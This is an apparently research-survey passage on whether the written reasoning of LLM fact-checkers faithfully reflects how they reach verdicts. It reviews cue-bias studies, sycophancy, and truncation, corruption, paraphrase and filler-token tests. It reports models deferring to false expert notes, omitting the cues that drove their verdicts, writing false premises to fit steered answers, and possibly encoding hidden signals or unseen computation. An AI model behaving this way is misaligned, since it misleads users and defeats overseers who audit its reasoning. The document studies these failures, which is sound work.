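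A prompt explaining that ratings should not decide the verdict increased the number of changes in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The same prompt advised models to hold back when they had only low-trust evidence, which seems to explain most of the increase. Qwen3-8B's rate of changes also rose, from 10.5% to 15.0%, after a short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The reward did not refer to the ratings, but every training claim with a low-trust source was labeled "refuted", so the model could have learned the association from the training data.

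This study comes close to measuring what an auditor needs, since it uses a verification benchmark and has the models write a rationale. It measures their verdicts, confidence and requests for evidence, but not whether the rationale mentions the rating.

Models may also be poor at weighing sources that have no rating. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports a large test in which models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones at close to chance level and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. A fact-checker with the same weakness could favour a famous newspaper over a little-known statistics office.

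### Who made the claim

The speaker's job seems to have almost no effect on current models' verdicts. AlDahoul and Zaki (*From Leniency to Suspicion*, 2026) asked models whether social media posts built from PolitiFact claims were true, changing only the poster's job, for instance from line cook to accountant. In October 2026 they ran 800 claims through seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. All seven called posts false equally often or slightly less often when the poster had a lower-status job, and the largest difference was 1.07 percentage points. In an open model, OLMo-2 32B, about 2% of matched pairs received different verdicts.

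The commercial models did use the profile. The six models that rated how likely a post was to be false gave ratings 1.3 to 7.0 points higher, out of 100, when the poster had two earlier posts rated false. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a poster with a poor track record when the prompt contains no evidence, as here, but the record should matter much less once the police figures are available.

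The result covers one type of speaker cue. AlDahoul and Zaki cite other work in which a speaker's gender changed true-or-false verdicts on LIAR statements and party labels shifted models' judgments. The models in their own study answered with a word or a number, so there were no explanations to examine.

Nationality had a much larger effect in a study of opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the statement to "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. The models gave 192,000 ratings, each with an explanation.

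With no author given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of models. Attributing the same text to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, developed by a Chinese company, had the largest drop, 6.18 points overall and 24.43 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.22 points and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51 points, which was not statistically significant.

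In the examples that Germani and Spitale quote, the models mention the cue in their explanations. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 85 when the stated author was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95 for "a person" and 0 for "a person from the USA", explaining that the statement did not match the American system. Both models seem to have rated how well the opinion suited its supposed author.

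The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often models mention a cue, and agreeing with an opinion is different from judging a fact. But they do show why disclosure is useful. If a fact-checker wrote that it rejected the crime claim because "a senator from the governing party would not say this", any reader could see the mistake, which a trace containing only arithmetic would hide.

### What the user thinks, and how the claim is worded

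Language models tend to go along with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured it on 42,608 factual questions with short, definite answers. They gave 14 open-weight models each question alone, with a correct user opinion, and with an incorrect one, wording the opinions in 21 ways. An incorrect opinion led the models to abandon about a fifth of the answers they had got right without it.

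The most damaging wording, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next most damaging wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field and lowered accuracy by 16 points. It made very little difference whether users claimed to be experts themselves or how much they pressured the model. The "we" result may overstate the problem, because a model that replies with X has correctly answered what "we" think. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. They also told the models to answer without reasoning, so the study can't show whether the models would have mentioned the opinion in an explanation.

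*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a false claim from an apparently credible source moved models far more often than the user's belief did. Part of this effect comes from the label alone. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), an anonymous source and an "expert" gave the same two-sentence argument against a model's answer. The expert label made three models reverse their answers more often, by 4.4 to 5.6 points.

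An opinion can also reach a fact-checker as a note from an earlier reviewer. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could use tools to investigate whether another AI system had completed its task. One of the five datasets covers checking claims on the open web. Each judge assessed every item three times, then three more times with an added note stating that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's majority verdict. Depending on the judge and the dataset, the false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

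Brown and colleagues used another model to compare the runs with and without the note. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the expert. The contradiction between findings and verdict is visible in the text of these runs. This is the nearest existing work to a joint measure of verdict changes and their explanations on a claim-checking task, but it sorts the failures by type and does not count how many explanations name the note. Notes that asserted a fault influenced the main judge much more than notes that asked it to look for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might".

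The phrase around a claim can change which question a model answers. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open-weight models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models often failed to confirm the belief when X was false. Accuracy was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones with "I vaguely remember" and 28 points lower with "I believe", but 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt".

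A language model sorted a sample of the chains of thought by strategy and found that 43% mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those chains led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". In this case, a reader of the chains of thought could have spotted the problem beforehand. The experiment measures whether models confirm a belief, so it doesn't show how often verdicts on the claim itself shift. A fact-checker could make the opposite error and, when a user writes "I'm certain that crime doubled, right?", answer about the user's certainty instead of about crime.

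### A cue that corrects the answer

All the cues so far can push a model towards a wrong verdict, but a cue can also push it towards the right one. In that case, neither the verdict nor the argument gives the reader any reason for suspicion. In *Correct but Incomplete*, a paper for the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie put the correct answer into the prompt as a user's guess. They asked six small open-weight models 450 questions in science, arithmetic and yes/no factual knowledge, and requested a chain of thought before each answer.

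For each model, they sampled 30 questions that it had answered wrongly without the guess and correctly with it. One of the researchers read all 180 chains of thought. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the chains never acknowledged the guess. Of those that left it out, 37% to 59% were logically valid arguments for the correct answer.

The rates are rough because they are based on 30 cases per model, read by one person. The yes/no questions are the closest the study comes to claim verification, but without the guess, the six models' accuracy on them ranged from 10% to 44%, which is worse than chance. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been badly formatted, and part of the improvement may have come from the guess showing the model the expected answer format.

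The finding still matters for fact-checking. Suppose a checker wrongly supports the crime claim, but refutes it with four lines of arithmetic when the user adds "I'd guess it only went up by half". The trace is grounded and correct, but the next user, who offers no guess, still gets the wrong verdict.

### Bias in the search for evidence

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that a fact-checking system's verdicts barely changed when they varied the slant of the text it used to search for evidence. They used a smaller version of HerO, an open pipeline that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, searches for real evidence that resembles the article, and then gives a verdict based on that evidence. They ran 500 AVeriTeC claims through the pipeline under each of three conditions, asking the model for an article that supported the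 claim, one that refuted it, or a balanced one.

The instructions changed the evidence considerably. The overlap between the two sets of documents, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. If the sets were the same size, between 28% and 41% of the documents in each were missing from the other.

The verdicts changed much less. Asking for supportive articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by 4 points. Neither of the other two instructions changed any share by more than 0.8 points.

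These figures are changes in totals, so verdict changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Bakke and Heggelund trace one claim, that the American politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that paid $75 million over hospice fraud. The original pipeline and its three variants gave it three different verdicts. The supportive instruction was weaker than intended, because the model refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims.

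The bias also entered at a different point than a speaker's name would. The step that produced the verdict saw the evidence gathered under the biased instruction but not the instruction itself. The study is good evidence that a moderately slanted search need not distort a checker's overall results, but it gives little reason to think that a model would be unaffected by seeing a senator's name when it decides the verdict.

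### An audit of 200 claims

Published studies don't supply both numbers for a fact-checker, so an auditor has to measure them. Suppose an auditor gives a checker 200 claims with fixed evidence, once with "posted by a senator" and once with "posted by a student", and 36 verdicts differ. The auditor then reruns the senator version unchanged, and 10 verdicts differ from the first senator run. Finally, the auditor reads the traces from the first senator run for the 36 claims and finds that four give the senator as a reason.

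- Verdict shift rate: 36 / 200 = 18%
- Shift on a plain rerun: 10 / 200 = 5%
- Excess shift: 18% − 5% = 13 percentage points, or 26 claims
- Cue mention rate: 4 / 36 = 11%

The label's estimated effect is the 13-point excess. With only 200 claims, its plausible range is about 7 to 19 points if the two rates are treated as independent. The mention rate is less certain, with a plausible range of about 4% to 25%, because it is based on only 36 traces.

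The mention rate also slightly understates how often the checker reports a label's influence. About 10 of the 36 verdicts would probably have changed without any new label, so their traces had no influence to report. If all four mentions belong to the other 26 claims, the rate is 4 / 26, or 15%. A single rerun can't show which verdicts would have changed anyway. Judging each claim several times under each label, as Brown and colleagues did, helps. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, used three runs per claim and reported the share of claims that received the same verdict every time.

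The auditor should also record the direction of each change. If 28 of the 36 changes favoured the senator and 8 favoured the student, the net shift is 20 claims, or 10 percentage points. The two judge studies report this kind of figure. It measures favouritism better than the 18% rate of changed verdicts, which is more useful for measuring how unstable the verdicts are.

Extra versions of the prompt can show whether the senator in particular is changing the verdicts. One version would leave out the speaker, as in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), which compares answers attributed to people with a bare assertion of the same answer. Another would change an irrelevant detail, as AlDahoul and Zaki did with posters' star signs and favourite colours. If a star sign changes as many verdicts as a senator does, the checker is reacting to any change in its prompt.

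The auditor should also count a trace as mentioning the speaker only if it uses the speaker as a reason for the verdict. A trace may well begin with "The senator claims that violent crime doubled", which only restates the prompt. The two judges that kept mentioning ethnicity without a matching shift show how far such restatements could inflate the mention rate. A person should read the traces, which takes an hour or two for 36 short ones.

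Researchers disagree about whether the other 32 traces are unfaithful or only incomplete. Either way, a reader who sees one of the 36 changed verdicts has about a one in nine chance of learning from the trace that the senator influenced it. If a commercial service hides its trace, the auditor can make the same count only from the displayed justification or the summary.

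## Cutting the reasoning short: how early the verdict is settled

Changing the speaker's name shows an auditor whether that detail changes the verdict, but not whether the written steps helped produce it. The truncation test addresses this by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the verdict immediately.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the test at Anthropic in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their main model, which the company had trained to act as a helpful assistant, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They followed the same procedure on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

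1. The model reasoned step by step about each question 100 times. The chains of thought averaged four sentences.
2. The researchers cut each chain after every sentence, so a four-sentence chain gave five versions, from no reasoning to all of it.
3. They put each version back into the prompt and asked for the most likely answer.
4. They counted how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain.

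Plotting the share of matches against the share of reasoning kept gives a curve that always ends at 100%. A curve that starts near 100% means the model rarely needed its reasoning. To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues measured the area between each curve and the 100% line. A larger area means more answers depended on the later steps.

| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
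|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | .44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | .26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | .12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | .12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | .11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | .07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | .05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | .02 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on the algebra problems and less than 10% on the three sets of school science questions. None of the eight tasks is claim verification. The closest is TruthfulQA, which has an area of .11, near the low end.

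The area is a poor guide to whether reasoning improves the answers. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the area was the second largest. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points. A chain of thought can therefore change many answers without improving them overall, which matters for the comparisons of fact-checkers below.

### Two curves for a fact-checker

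*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate the area between the curve and 100%. For each pair of neighbouring cuts, the average gap between the curve and 100% is multiplied by the distance between the cuts, and the results are added up.

Suppose an auditor tests two checkers that choose among four verdicts, cutting every trace at the same five points. The figures are invented.

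| Share of the trace kept | Checker A: matches | Checker A: gap | Checker B: matches | Checker B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .90 | .10 | .40 | .60 |
| 25% | .94 | .06 | .50 | .50 |
| 50% | .96 | .04 | .70 | .30 |
| 75% | .98 | .02 | .90 | .10 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

- Checker A: .25 × (.08 + .05 + .03 + .01) = .0425, or about .04
- Checker B: .25 × (.55 + .40 + .20 + .05) = .30

When checker A has to answer before writing any reasoning, it gives the same verdict as it does after the full trace on nine claims in ten. Checker B changes its verdict on six claims in ten, mostly in the middle of the trace. These averages can mislead someone reading a single trace, because the one claim in ten on which checker A needs its reasoning may be the kind that people send to a fact-checker. Shen and colleagues found that, on logic questions, early answering agreed with experts' labels for individual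 chains of thought little better than chance, or worse.

The number of labels and their balance also affect the score. If early verdicts never matched the final one, the area with these five cuts would be .88. But a checker with two equally common labels will match its final verdict half the time by guessing, which lowers the area to .44. If it calls 80% of claims "refuted" and guesses in the same proportions, 68% of its guesses will match, and the area falls to .28. This last checker depends completely on its trace, yet it scores lower than checker B. Lopsided labels are common in fact-checking because most claims that reach a checker are false, so an auditor should report the chance level next to the area.

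Counting matches also misses changes in confidence. *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer measure based on the probability the model gives to its final answer:

drop at step *i* = log p(answer | question, full trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before *i*)

Suppose the model gives "refuted" a probability of .70 after step 1 of the crime trace and .98 after step 4. The verdict doesn't change, so a count of matching verdicts shows no effect, but cutting the reasoning after step 1 lowers the log probability of "refuted" by log(.98/.70), or about .34. The remaining steps made the model much more confident in its verdict. An auditor needs access to the model's probabilities to calculate the drop.

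Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the area to compare ways of eliciting reasoning. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it averaged 10.8 on a scale of 0 to 100 across four question-answering tasks. When the model instead split each question into smaller ones, answered those in separate conversations and combined the answers, the area rose to 20.5, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. Some fact-checking systems also break a claim into questions, which suggests that their verdicts may depend more on the written steps, though the study did not test claim verification.

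### Larger models needed the reasoning less

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters, counting how often reasoning first changed a model's answer. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest one. On addition problems, answers also changed less often with larger models and easier sums. They explain that a more capable model can often answer without writing out its reasoning.

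Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. The Llama 2 models also changed their answers less often as they got larger. But some very small models seemed to ignore their reasoning too, because they favoured a particular answer letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing two shares:

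corrected score = share of answers that stay the same with and without reasoning / share that keep the same letter when the options are shuffled

A model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A capable model that keeps 90% of its answers and repeats its letter on a quarter of the shuffled questions scores .90/.25 = 3.6. After the correction, the small models no longer looked unfaithful, but accuracy now accounted for 74% of the variation in the scores. The measure mostly reflected how good a model was at the task, and Bentham and colleagues doubt that it reveals much about faithfulness.

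All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding that 13 billion parameters was the best size is only of historical interest. The general point, that a model depends less on its written steps when the task is easy for it, is more likely to last and applies to some extent to reasoning models. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut the traces of reasoning models and added a sentence stating that the model had enough information to answer. With three quarters of the trace, the models lost almost no accuracy. With one quarter, they kept nearly half of their originally correct solutions, and some wrong ones became correct. The added sentence may itself have affected the answers, and the study tested problem solving rather than fact-checking.

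### An early verdict can have a true explanation

A flat curve shows that the model could reach its verdict without writing out the reasons, but not that the reasons are false. Twice 412 is 824, and a large model may well make that comparison internally while it processes the prompt. If it then writes out the division, the trace gives the real grounds for the verdict, though only after the fact. Another model might settle on "refuted" because alarming claims about crime are usually false, and then write the same division. Both models would have curves close to 100% throughout.

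Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion can be faithful, but they treat an early answer as a warning sign because such reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful.

An auditor can distinguish the two models by changing the evidence instead of the trace. Suppose the auditor changes the 2023 figure to 830 and asks the model for a verdict without reasoning. If the model switches to "supported", its early verdict depends on the figures, as the trace implies. If it still answers "refuted", the verdict depends on something else. This test needs no access to the trace, so it works on commercial services too.

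A large area doesn't guarantee that the trace is faithful either. If a senator's name leads the model to remark on police records, and that remark decides the verdict, the trace will score high on the truncation test even though it never mentions the senator.

### Reading the answer from internal activity

Truncation shows what a model answers when the experimenter cuts its reasoning short. Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes at each word. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that translates a small Google model's activity into words. In one example, the model read a question about an Australian landmark, to which the answer is Canberra. At the question mark, "Canberra" already ranked first in the later stages of processing, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. The written explanation may still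 be accurate, since the model probably had to identify the country to find the capital.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied how early the answer is settled in five small open models. They used four tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a statement about history contains an anachronism. These tasks resemble claim verification without evidence. They recorded each model's activity immediately before it began to reason, and subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no" from the average for questions it went on to answer "yes". They then used the difference to predict the model's answers to new questions.

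They scored the predictions by the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were at least .988 on anachronisms and social norms, and from .81 to .96 on sport, but only .69 to .88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the models seem to have worked out many of those answers while writing.

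The team then added the "yes" or "no" pattern to the model's activity while it wrote its reasoning. This often reversed the answer, more often than adding a random pattern of the same size did. The reasoning changed to fit the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from it. In other cases, the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow from them.

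This is fairly strong evidence that a model can write false premises to support an answer that something else has pushed it towards. It is weaker evidence that the activity before the reasoning settles the answer, because the researchers altered the activity throughout the reasoning. Random patterns also reversed a fair number of answers, and in a reasoning model neither kind of pattern reversed many.

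*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a reasoning model had written any of its trace, simple predictors could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether it would call an outside tool. Pushing the model's internal activity toward or away from a tool call changed some of the decisions. Fact-checking systems often have to make a similar choice about whether to search for more evidence. If the same result holds for them, a trace that explains why the model did or did not search may describe a choice that was largely made before the explanation began.

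How early the answer appears depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the models' internal activity much earlier than another model could infer it from the text. The gap was much smaller on difficult science questions. The written reasoning changed course almost only in responses where the internal signal also shifted, so these changes seem to reflect real uncertainty. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that on step-by-step tasks, such as working out whether a count is odd or even, the exact answer became readable only about one step before the end.

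Han, Kim and Jeon pointed out a problem with reading a model's answer from its activity partway through a trace in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). Just before a model writes a name, its activity has to contain that name, whether or not it will be the final answer. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidates, at the point just before it first mentioned a wrong one. A predictor identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time (23.4% by chance), but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (18.6% by chance).

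The pattern reversed in a different model that answered exam questions with reasoning switched on, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. Han and colleagues could not establish why, since the model, the task and the method all differed. Their caution applies less directly to Cox and colleagues, who measured the activity before the reasoning began, when the model was not about to write the answer. Even so, a readable "yes" at that point might represent only how plausible the statement sounds, and the model could still reach a different verdict as it reasons.

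### How little reasoning the benchmarks require

Any capable model should produce a flat curve on an easy task, so the content of fact-checking benchmarks matters. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sorted the 24,100 rationales that GPT-4o-mini had written for LLMAggreFact by the kind of reasoning they used, and reviewed 1,000 by hand.

Most rationales consisted only of finding a passage that stated or contradicted the claim. Step-by-step checking was rare, appearing in about 0.9% of cases even in the dataset where it was most common. In one dataset, about half of the claims required combining several pieces of information, while in another, more than 70% of the rationales cited a lack of necessary information in the document.

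These figures probably understate how much reasoning the benchmark requires, because the team discarded the roughly 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label. Those examples probably include many of the harder claims. The categories also describe what GPT-4o-mini wrote, which may differ from what the claim needed or how the model reached its verdict. Still, the imbalance is large enough to suggest that a truncation test on LLMAggreFact would mostly show that matching sentences is easy.

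The crime claim, which needs a division or at least a doubling, is unlike most of the benchmark. Another atypical example in the paper pairs a claim that water boils at 100°C with a document that gives the boiling point as 212°F. A seven-billion-parameter verifier that gives no reasons rejected the claim. A one-billion-parameter verifier that writes a rationale rightly accepted it, although its rationale falsely equated 100°C with 100°F before converting correctly.

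### Checkers with and without reasoning

Most evidence on fact-checkers compares accuracy with and without reasoning. This resembles the first point of a truncation curve, but accuracy can hide changes in the verdicts. Suppose a checker gets 90 of 100 claims right without reasoning. If reasoning corrects its ten errors and introduces ten others, 20 verdicts change but accuracy stays the same. A difference in accuracy therefore gives only a minimum for the share of verdicts that reasoning changed, and a difference of zero gives no information about that share.

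The effect is largest in small models. Rao and colleagues raised their one-billion-parameter model's score by about 20 points, to 78.1, by training it to write rationales. MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter verifier that doesn't reason in writing, scored almost the same, 77.4, so written steps seem to make up for a lack of size on this benchmark. Without the rationale training, asking the small model to think step by step lowered its score from 55.7 to 51.4.

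The 20-point gap may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. On a second benchmark, of scientific claims, the version without rationales scored 21.7, while guessing between two labels would give 50. A score that low suggests that something besides the missing rationales went wrong.

Larger models gained less from reasoning on PolitiFact claims. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025, including four reasoning models, on about 6,000 claims with PolitiFact's six ratings. Without evidence, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that gives each rating equal weight. The reasoning models that beat their standard counterparts did so by 0.06 on average, and another scored 0.03 lower than its counterpart. Adding summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the standard models' scores by 0.26 to 0.66.

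The small gain is unsurprising because reasoning can't supply facts that a model doesn't have. The large gain doesn't show that the models used evidence well, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which a model could copy. The reasoning models also differed from their counterparts in ways other than reasoning, so the study can't isolate the effect of the trace.

Reasoning may also leave a model's judgment of its sources unchanged. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with faulty numbers influenced four models about as much as sources with sound ones, whether or not the models reasoned first. The study tested how models weigh sources, not their verdicts on claims, but a fact-checker with this weakness would accept a wrong figure even after reasoning.

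### Altered numbers

The best comparison comes from *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), which tests the same model with and without reasoning. It uses real claims about statistics, paired with evidence, and alters the numbers in true claims in six ways that make them false, for example by changing a revenue of 5,000,000 dollars to "fifty million dollars". The model then labels each claim true or false. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts without reasoning and then with it.

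| Change to a true claim | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct verdict: true) | 82 → 87 | 84 → 86 | 83 → 72 |
| A different number, written in words | 56 → 69 | 59 → 78 | 84 → 83 |
| "About" a wrong number | 89 → 85 | 78 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| A range that excludes the right number | 82 → 87 | 80 → 88 | 93 → 90 |
| A random number of the same length | 89 → 85 | 85 → 88 | 97 → 90 |
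| A minus sign before a percentage | 39 → 32 | 43 → 34 | 55 → 59 |
| The digits replaced with # signs | 23 → 11 | 16 → 12 | 26 → 17 |

Reasoning must have changed at least 19% of Qwen3's verdicts on claims where the wrong number was written in words. It usually made Gemini slightly worse. The minus-sign results cover only 51 claims, so Gemini's four-point gain there amounts to two claims. The last row is also debatable, because a claim with its number hidden is arguably unverifiable, and the models could not give that verdict.

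Wrong verdicts came with longer reasoning traces. Qwen3's traces averaged 876 tokens (words or pieces of words) when its verdict was wrong and 397 when it was right. Aarnes and Setty attribute this to overthinking, but difficult claims could cause both the longer traces and the errors.

Some of the traces explained the errors well. The models dismissed the minus sign as a typing error, filled in the hidden digits from the evidence, or treated $330,000 as close enough to $300,000. When the prompt included examples of altered claims, the models became stricter and caught more of the changes. Qwen3's accuracy on minus signs rose from 34% to 74%, but its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 86% to 71%. The examples had made it more likely to answer "false" in general, which someone reading a single trace would probably miss.

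The problem persists in newer models. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 Pro caught 74.0% of such changes. It caught between 86% and 93% of the wrong numbers, ranges and approximations, but only 39% of the minus signs and 17% of the hidden digits. GPT-5's results in the earlier study were almost the same. The remaining failures seem to come from how the models interpret odd-looking claims, which more capable reasoning doesn't necessarily change.

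Small Qwen3 models did much better after training on altered claims, scoring up to 98.7%. The training examples contained claims, evidence and labels, but no written reasoning to imitate. However, the skill was narrower than this score suggests. On pairs of real Wikipedia revisions in which the number in the evidence changed but the claim stayed the same, one of the trained models got both versions right in only 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for the untrained model.

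In one error, the trained model accepted $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, even though the claim set a minimum. Training on both kinds of change fixed this, with about 98% accuracy on each test. A checker with this flaw could pass a test built from altered claims and still accept that violent crime had doubled when the count rose from 412 to 820.

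## Corrupting, paraphrasing and forcing: whether the verdict follows the written reasoning

The truncation test removes part of a trace. Other tests change its content or wording and check whether the verdict also changes.

### Mistakes, rewording and dots

Lanham and colleagues ran three such tests on the 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks from their truncation test, so none of the results come from claim verification.

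In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence of a chain of thought to include an error. The main model then continued the reasoning from that sentence and answered. In one example, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The main model used the wrong figure, calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose 4.67% from the answer options.

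Lanham and colleagues scored the results as they had scored truncation, so a larger area again means that the answers depended more on the text. The area was .52 for algebra, .31 for logic, .20 for common misconceptions and .07 for the easiest school science, and the tasks ranked almost exactly as they had under truncation. The algebra result shows that the model's answers there depended at least partly on its written reasoning.

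A small area is harder to interpret. By the researchers' own estimate, up to a fifth of the planted sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake, and a real mistake doesn't always affect the answer. Changing the crime ratio from 1.5 to 1.6 is a mistake, but the claim is still refuted. An auditor needs an error that ought to reverse the verdict, such as 2.0, and the model's continuation can then go three ways:

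- It follows the error: "Doubling needs a ratio of 2, and this reaches it." The verdict becomes "supported".
- It repairs the error openly: "In fact, 618 divided by 412 is 1.5." The verdict stays at "refuted".
- It leaves the 2.0 uncorrected and answers "refuted" anyway.

The test as Lanham and colleagues ran it measures only whether the answer changed, so it does not distinguish reasoning that openly corrects the error from reasoning that leaves it uncorrected.

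The paraphrasing test checks only whether the wording of the reasoning carries hidden information. A checker might write "divided by" when it leans towards "refuted" and "over" when it leans towards "supported", then use that signal to give its verdict. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the main model continued from there. They did not reword whole chains because the last steps usually state the answer. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, which is good evidence that this model's gains from reasoning did not come from hidden signals in the wording.

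Passing the paraphrasing test doesn't show that the written reasoning determined the verdict. Suppose a fact-checker reached its verdict because of a senator's name and wrote the arithmetic afterwards. Rewording the arithmetic would leave the verdict unchanged, and the written reasoning would still omit the senator.

The filler test replaces the whole chain with dots. Extra words give a model more computation before it answers, so reasoning might help even if its content is irrelevant. To test this, Lanham and colleagues used strings of dots up to the length of the longest chain for each question. Accuracy never rose above the level without reasoning, and it fell slightly on two tasks.

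That result no longer holds for all models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had already warned that filler might help at larger scale, even though it did not help models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 51% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about equally well. When allowed to reason first, it solved about 91%, so the gain from filler was small by comparison. On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 43% to 57% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53% to 32%, and it did not significantly change the GPT models' accuracy. Some recent models can therefore do a little useful work that their text doesn't show, at least in mathematics.

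### Planting a whole argument

A single wrong sentence is easy to overlook. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) instead inserts a complete flawed argument. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven tasks. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that led to a particular wrong answer. GPT-5 screened the arguments, and human reviewers checked a sample. The researchers then placed each argument at the start of a reasoning model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They tested 12 models with downloadable weights.

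A model counted as faithful on a problem only if it met three conditions:

- Without the planted argument, its reasoning, explanation and answer all agreed.
- With the planted argument, they also agreed, or the text identified the flaw that made it change course.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

The team left out problems on which the model had already reached the planted conclusion by itself.

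One of the seven tasks is claim verification, with 939 problems from the SCITAB dataset. Each problem involves deciding whether a table in a scientific paper supports a claim, much like checking the crime claim against two figures. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each of seven models was faithful, and the average for all 12 models.

| Model | Claims about tables | All seven tasks |
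|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 89.8 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Qwen 32B) | 82.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super 49B | 69.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.1 | 42.0 |
| Magistral Small | 42.7 | 26.1 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| All 12 models | 57.9 | 50.3 |

Results were better for claim verification than for mathematics (28.1%) or coding (24.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a wrong step in mathematics before it can reach an answer, and models often do so without mentioning it.

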